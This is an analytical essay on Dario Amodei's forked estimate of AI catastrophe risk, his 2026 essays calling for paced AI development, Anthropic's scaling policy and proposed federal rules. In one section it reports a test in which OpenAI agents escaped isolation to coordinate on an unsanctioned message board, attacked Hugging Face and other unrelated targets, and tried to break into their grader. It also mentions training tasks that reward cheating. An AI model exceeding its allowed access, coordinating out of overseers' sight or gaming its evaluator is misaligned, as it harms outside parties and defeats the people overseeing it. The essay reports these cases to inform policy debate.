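On 12 September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on CNN whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and what percentage chance he gave it. Amodei gave no percentage. He had published an essay that day calling for slower development, and he wanted to talk about what people could do to change the odds.

### The forked estimate

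Amodei answered that the future "forks into different paths", The Tribune reports, with very little risk on the right ones. On the wrong ones, he said, the risk "could be even higher" than the flat 10% he had just used as an example. Cooper had asked about extinction, but Amodei answered about things going wrong in general, so these rough descriptions don't apply to extinction alone. He also thinks going too slowly could be disastrous, so the right path isn't simply the slowest one.

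With only two paths, his view has the same form as the calculation by date:

overall risk = q × low risk + (1 − q) × high risk

Here q is the chance that companies and governments make good choices. The low risk is the chance of catastrophe if they do, and the high risk is the chance if they don't. Amodei has not given a value for any of the three. Suppose, for illustration, that the two risks are 2% and 40%. Someone who thinks good choices are 79% likely would then put the overall risk at about 10%, and someone who thinks they are 39% likely would put it at about 25%.

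Two people who agree about the technology could therefore arrive at opposite ends of Amodei's old range if they differ on how they expect people to choose. A pessimist's 70% couldn't come from these numbers, because the overall risk can't exceed the risk on the wrong path. The pessimist must think that AI itself is more dangerous, at least on that path.

Amodei's complaint about flat numbers is reasonable, because they don't show how much good choices could reduce the risk. In this example, each percentage point added to q lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. Someone who can influence those choices can see that raising q is worthwhile without knowing its value.

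But anyone deciding whether companies should build powerful AI at all does need to know q. If q is 90%, the overall risk in the example is about 6%, and if q is 20%, it is about 32%. Most people have almost no control over what AI companies do, so for them the companies' choices are largely a matter of chance. Amodei's old figure included a guess about those choices, though he never stated it separately. His new answer leaves the guess out, and he should still give the public an estimate of q.

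He also has to say in advance what the right path is. Otherwise, somebody could explain any catastrophe by claiming that people chose badly, and no evidence could count against the view that good choices make the risk very low. His two essays on pacing, his term for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it, describe much of that path.

### Why he wants to slow down

In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

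The best outside evidence for the faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out two months after the essay. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), their estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The true figure could be as low as 1.3 times. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

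The finding has some weaknesses. The index behind it measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers were still in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. Even so, METR had little reason to exaggerate, and its estimate fits what Amodei had said in September.

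The attack on Hugging Face took place during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Amodei feared what a more capable swarm could do. He urged every leading AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

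He told CNN that such behaviour arises because some training tasks encourage the model to cheat or hack, which developers didn't intend and discover only when they look back at the tasks. In Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he says that slower development would give companies more time to find and remove these tasks. Haste could make AI more dangerous in this way, and Anthropic had already found such faults when it reviewed its own training environments that spring.

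His plan had three steps, each harder than the one before:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, The Indian Express reports, and would check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, including during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
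2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who coordinate the timing of their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government to sit in on the talks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. They could begin with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and with compulsory testing before release, and might later agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a full worldwide pause is unlikely, because verifying it would be extremely difficult.

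### What "an extra year or two" concedes

The essay says that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. If that is true, powerful AI in 2027 would be much more dangerous than equally powerful AI in 2029 that developers had spent two more years learning to align. Amodei therefore accepts the main premise of people who think an early date should raise the 25% estimate.

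He may even accept a stronger version of it than they need. In the earlier example by date, the risk was 27.5% for early AI and 15% for late AI, a ratio of less than two, even though late AI could be decades away. If "greatly" means by half, and one or two extra years could reduce the risk that much, the date would matter more than that example assumed.

The concession depends on how developers use the time. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, and a delay now would achieve little if nobody used it to work on alignment. His 25% estimate wasn't necessarily too low when he gave it, because he may already have expected a rush.

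However, there is some evidence that the pace of progress surprised Amodei. He told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he hadn't fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like, and he called the faster pace "a warning sign that we need to slow down". Someone who learns that he has less time than he had planned for should raise his estimate of the chance of failure, unless other news offsets it. Amodei may have thought that his rivals' support for pacing offset it, or that current models had done so by turning out to be easier to study than he had feared. He hasn't said, and without a new figure nobody can tell how much the faster progress changed his view.

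### The second essay and the Race to the Top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei writes that even in his early years in the field, people sometimes imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this was wrong because people could change the size of the risk. Yet he gave flat probabilities from 2022 to 2025. Those numbers are compatible with his view if they were only shorthand, as he told Cooper, but most of his listeners could not have known that.

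The essay gives examples of choices that affect the risk. Whether somebody can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

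He doesn't say how small. A 1% chance of a catastrophe for civilization would be very small beside 25%, but intolerable by the safety standards for aircraft or nuclear power. The exact value makes little difference to the overall risk, because nearly all of that risk comes from the chance of bad choices. With q at 39% and a high risk of 40%, cutting the low risk from 2% to 0.1% reduces the total only from about 25% to about 24%.

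Amodei tries to make good choices more common through a strategy he calls the Race to the Top. A company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds commercially can lead its rivals to copy its safety practices. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done this. The commitment to embedded evaluators also fits his account. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same commitment.

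The strategy works best for the company in the lead, but Amodei admits that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefits don't justify this, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

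In terms of the fork, the Race to the Top raises q but may also raise the high risk. Starting from a total of about 25%, raising q from 39% to 50% would lower the total to 21%. If the faster race also raised the high risk from 40% to 50%, the total would be 26%, slightly higher than at the start. Amodei says Anthropic's track record validates the strategy, but he can't observe how fast the field would have moved without the company.

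### Five principles for a law

Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. The second essay outlines a federal law for companies whose models are at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable in existence. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarize its five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
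2. A government agency, or outside organisations that it licenses, must test and audit the models. The government can block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Companies must accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
4. Companies must observe a waiting period before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The authorities can block the training or use of a model that passes a certain level of capability without safety and security to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

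He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these ideas. Amodei suggests that developers should at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially, and researchers could study the new model in the meantime. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. AI companies have used models for years on routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data. At the far extreme is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow.

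Such a rule would slow development most when progress was fastest. If AI could produce a new generation every month, adding a 60-day wait to each would cut the rate from twelve generations a year to about four. If a generation took ten months, the same wait would add only a fifth to that time. The rule would not stop companies' work, because they could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

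Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit. The company was also postponing its next model's training by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 further employees to safety and related work.

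### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these measures with its own model of AI progress. Lifland reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The six-week postponement by itself would gain only two or three days, though the project thought this estimate was slightly too low.

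The estimates for the longer wait favor Amodei's proposal because they assume that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. No such law exists, and his rule would cover only large improvements. Even with these assumptions, the longest estimated delay is five months, so the waiting period alone would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. However, an agency could extend the waiting period, and his fifth principle could delay a dangerous model for much longer if the authorities used it.

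Lifland thinks even a year or two of slower progress would be far too little, and wants many years. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably essential. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits.

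They also disagree about what a law should limit. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which Amodei considered but ranked second. Inspectors can measure computing power fairly easily, whereas under Amodei's plan officials would have to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its abilities. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Anthropic's 2026 risk ratings support his view, since they rested on informal judgement about what the evidence meant. The drawback of a cap is that it would slow careful and careless developers equally.

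Sceptics doubt that Anthropic's own measures are substantial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer who uses Claude every day, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the postponed training or will see when it begins. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days, and the essay doesn't say that anyone will check. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus in October, and the programmer accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check both measures if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

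### The promise to stop

When he rejected a pause, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise was less specific than one Anthropic had weakened nine months earlier.

That promise was in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. According to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, earlier versions said that Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safety and security measures were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with plans for safety work, regular risk reports, and commitments that depended more on rivals' actions. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued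 that if one responsible developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

This argument assumes that a careful developer can build safer AI than a careless one. If nobody could build it safely, care would make little difference, and Anthropic would have much less reason to stay in the race, even though rivals would carry on. Amodei's promise to stop is therefore consistent with the argument, and the company could have changed its policy in February and still have meant what he wrote in November.

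However, Amodei's promise applies only if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible, the pessimistic scenario the company described in 2023. A more likely problem is that safe AI is possible but nobody yet knows how to build it when the next dangerous model is ready for training. Evan Hubinger described much the same situation when he admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until it had the necessary safeguards, but the promise doesn't require this as long as Amodei believes a solution exists.

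It is also harder to hold the company to a promise about its beliefs. Under the old rule, an outsider could at least ask whether the listed safeguards were in place. Amodei hasn't said what evidence would convince him that safe AI is impossible, and the shareholders of a company that sells AI would lose a great deal if he reached that conclusion. OpenAI made a similar promise the day his essay was published. According to UA.News, it said it would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it, but it did not explain what should happen to companies that break the rules.

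Anthropic has still restrained itself in some cases since February. Tech Trenches reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei thought this had probably lost it "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June Anthropic called for a way for all leading developers to slow down or stop together. Anthropic's restraint is now mostly voluntary, so its value depends on who is in charge and how much pressure they are under.

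Some of the policy's thresholds also still depend on judgement. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the organisation's November report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. That was her own reading, but if people who know the policy well can't agree on when it applies, it does little to slow development.

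### How likely good choices are

The reaction to Amodei's plan is a starting point for estimating q. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, supported the September essay, which is encouraging because competition between their companies is a large part of the problem. Governments were less helpful. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto thought Amodei was mostly honest, but concluded from these reactions that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

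The prospects for a law improved in November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for a bill on AI safety. Trump, who may resist it, remains president until January 2029. Amodei estimates an even chance that powerful AI will have arrived by then.

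There is also reason to doubt that companies will support strong rules once Congress is writing them. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise that part, and Amodei's November essay asks for much stronger federal powers and more freedom for the states. Public pressure may have improved the company's position, which suggests that q depends partly on how closely people are watching.

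In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the AI industry and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and he told CBS that he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI. He would prefer some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments.

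Agreement with China is the least likely part of his plan. He told CBS that a global speed limit would be very difficult because a faster country would gain a large military advantage, and that he didn't know whether it was possible. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomed, but it does not limit progress. He has also argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years, a period ending between 2029 and 2031, would create more room to negotiate. He thinks powerful AI will more likely than not exist by then.

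The value of q therefore depends heavily on whether the right path requires an agreement with China. Suppose there is an 80% chance that companies accept embedded evaluators, a 50% chance that democratic countries then agree on limits, and a 25% chance that China then joins them. If the first two steps are enough, q is 40%, and the overall risk is about 25%, given a risk of 2% on the right path and 40% on the other. If all three are necessary, as Lifland thinks likely, q is 10% and the overall risk is about 36%. Two people who agree on the chance of each step could therefore differ by 11 points on the overall risk if they disagree about whether China's participation is necessary.
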